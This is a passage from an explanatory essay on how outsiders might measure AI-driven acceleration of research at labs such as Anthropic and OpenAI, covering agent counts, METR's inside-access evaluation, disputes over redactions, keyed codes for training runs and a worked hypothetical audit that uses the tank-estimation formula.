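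More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above in August, so a modest improvement could have moved many tasks into AL4. The rise from 1 to 26 percent therefore does not mean that Claude did 26 times as much research. The percentage also depends on how one weights the tasks. If Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those takes one hour while each of the others takes ten, it leads only about 3 percent of the hours.

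The share of Anthropic's code written by AI has a similar weakness, because it doesn't measure how much output has grown. If programmers who used to write 100 lines a day still write 100 and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80 percent and output has grown fivefold. The share would also be 80 percent if Claude wrote 80 of the original 100 lines and output stayed the same. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of the AI-written code has become the bottleneck.

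The number of agents is closer to a count of tanks. About 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Anthropic's monitoring figures allow a rough estimate of how many transcripts these agents produced. The company says that a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If these came from the same 30,000 running agents, and there are 10,080 minutes in a week, the average transcript covered three to six minutes:

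30,000 × 10,080 / 100,000,000 = 3.0, and 30,000 × 10,080 / 50,000,000 = 6.0

The number of agent instances started in a week could therefore be more than a thousand times the number running at one moment. But the published figures may not all cover the same activity. If they do, the just over a billion agent decisions that Anthropic analyzed in August would average only two to five per transcript, which seems low for agents that write and test code.

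OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows how well the company's successive models predict the next token in text kept out of their training. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower for better predictions. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. These figures help outsiders judge the pace of progress but not how many runs it took, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without OpenAI's text.

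Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that developers also track measures such as capital's share of research spending. If a company spends a growing share of its research budget on computing and a shrinking share on salaries, machines may be taking over work people used to do. Accountants already record both amounts for their own purposes, which should make this figure harder to distort than a rating.

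### Outside evaluators with inside access

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside evaluators see internal data. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like" access. It said some information, such as details of computing and training, was too sensitive to publish, so evaluators would examine it and report their conclusions.

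A separate METR investigation, begun in August, shows how much such access can add. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had data on computing used for training, spending on agents, lines of code, and pull requests, and it interviewed about 15 staff members.

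The report also disclosed unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. A fourth dated from 2022. Applying the tank formula to the numbers 2, 3 and 4 would be pointless, because Anthropic uses other codenames internally. But outsiders can still tell from the list that Anthropic completed at least three unreleased models in about four months, which they could not have learned from public version names.

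These models also affect estimates of growth. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argues that someone looking only at the public models could see one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate, while the internal models show continuing acceleration.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. Employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the index was rising only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true if progress is mostly limited by something other than the work AI speeds up, but the employees may also have overestimated the benefit.

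Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any nonpublic information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under the pilot seems much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the program falls short of the promise.

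### Objections to compulsory counts

Developers' main objection concerns trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining the cause of the speedup would be commercially damaging and could help others go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

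Concern about helping competitors is a better reason to hide methods than to hide counts. Competitors can't learn what the engineers tried from the number of training runs, although they might infer from a sudden increase that something had worked. Anthropic has already published its number of agents. OpenAI conceded that its perplexity figures would help competitors see where it stood, but published them anyway because it considered shared safety measures more urgent.

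A public list of unreleased models, with their sizes and dates, would also show thieves which ones were worth stealing. Developers could avoid this by giving each run a random-looking public code. The developer would number its runs 1, 2, 3 and so on, then use a secret key to turn each number into an eight-digit code. Run 1 might become 40718822 and run 2 might become 06935127. An auditor with the key could turn the codes back into numbers, while everyone else could only recognize a code they had seen before.

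Unlike random chassis numbers, these codes need no lookup table, and only the developer and the auditor need the key. If the key leaks, anyone can put all the codes made with it in order, so the developer should change it regularly. The developer should also send each code to the auditor when the run starts, so that no one can renumber the runs later.

A developer could also change the count by splitting one run into several or merging several into one, but neither would change the total computing used across all runs. New York's threshold already uses such a total for a single model, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training. A model that took 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations in the first stage and 0.4 × 10²⁶ in the second would be over the threshold even though neither stage was. Requiring developers to report the run numbers they already use to schedule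 jobs and trace errors would also discourage manipulation, because false numbers would confuse their own engineers.

### An invented audit

Suppose a developer declares that it carried out 400 training runs last quarter, numbered in order from 1. The auditor picks 12 runs at random by drawing saved results from the developer's storage, where each run has left one final result. The key shows that the highest run number among them is 571. The tank formula gives

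571 + 571/12 − 1 = 617.6

or about 618. If the developer used every number, a single run numbered above 400 is enough to prove the declaration false.

The developer replies that it assigns a number when an engineer schedules a run, and that many scheduled runs never start. The auditor picks 30 numbers at random from 1 to 571 and looks them up in the chip records. Of these, 21 (70 percent) belong to runs that took place. The corrected estimate is 0.7 × 618, or about 430 runs, with a standard deviation of about 60. The declared 400 is therefore plausible, but so is 500. If the auditor had 60 saved results and checked 300 numbers, and the same proportion were unused, the standard deviation would be under 20.

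The auditor has to use the chips' records because the developer could falsely claim that a real run never started.

The auditor also needs to check for runs without a number. If all 12 saved results have valid codes, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 22 percent of the runs in that storage went unnumbered. With 60 results, the limit falls to about 5 percent. This check would miss any run whose results the developer keeps somewhere else, but that run would still use chips, so the auditor can look for it by comparing the chip-hours of the numbered runs with all the chip-hours the developer used for training.
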